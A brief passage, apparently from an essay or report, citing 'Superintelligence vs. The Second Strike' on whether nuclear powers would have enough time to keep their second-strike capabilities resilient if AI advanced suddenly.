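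However, nuclear powers need time to make their forces resilient. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* observes that military technology has so far advanced slowly enough for them to restore their second-strike capabilities as new threats appeared, and that a sudden jump in AI might not give them enough time to do so.
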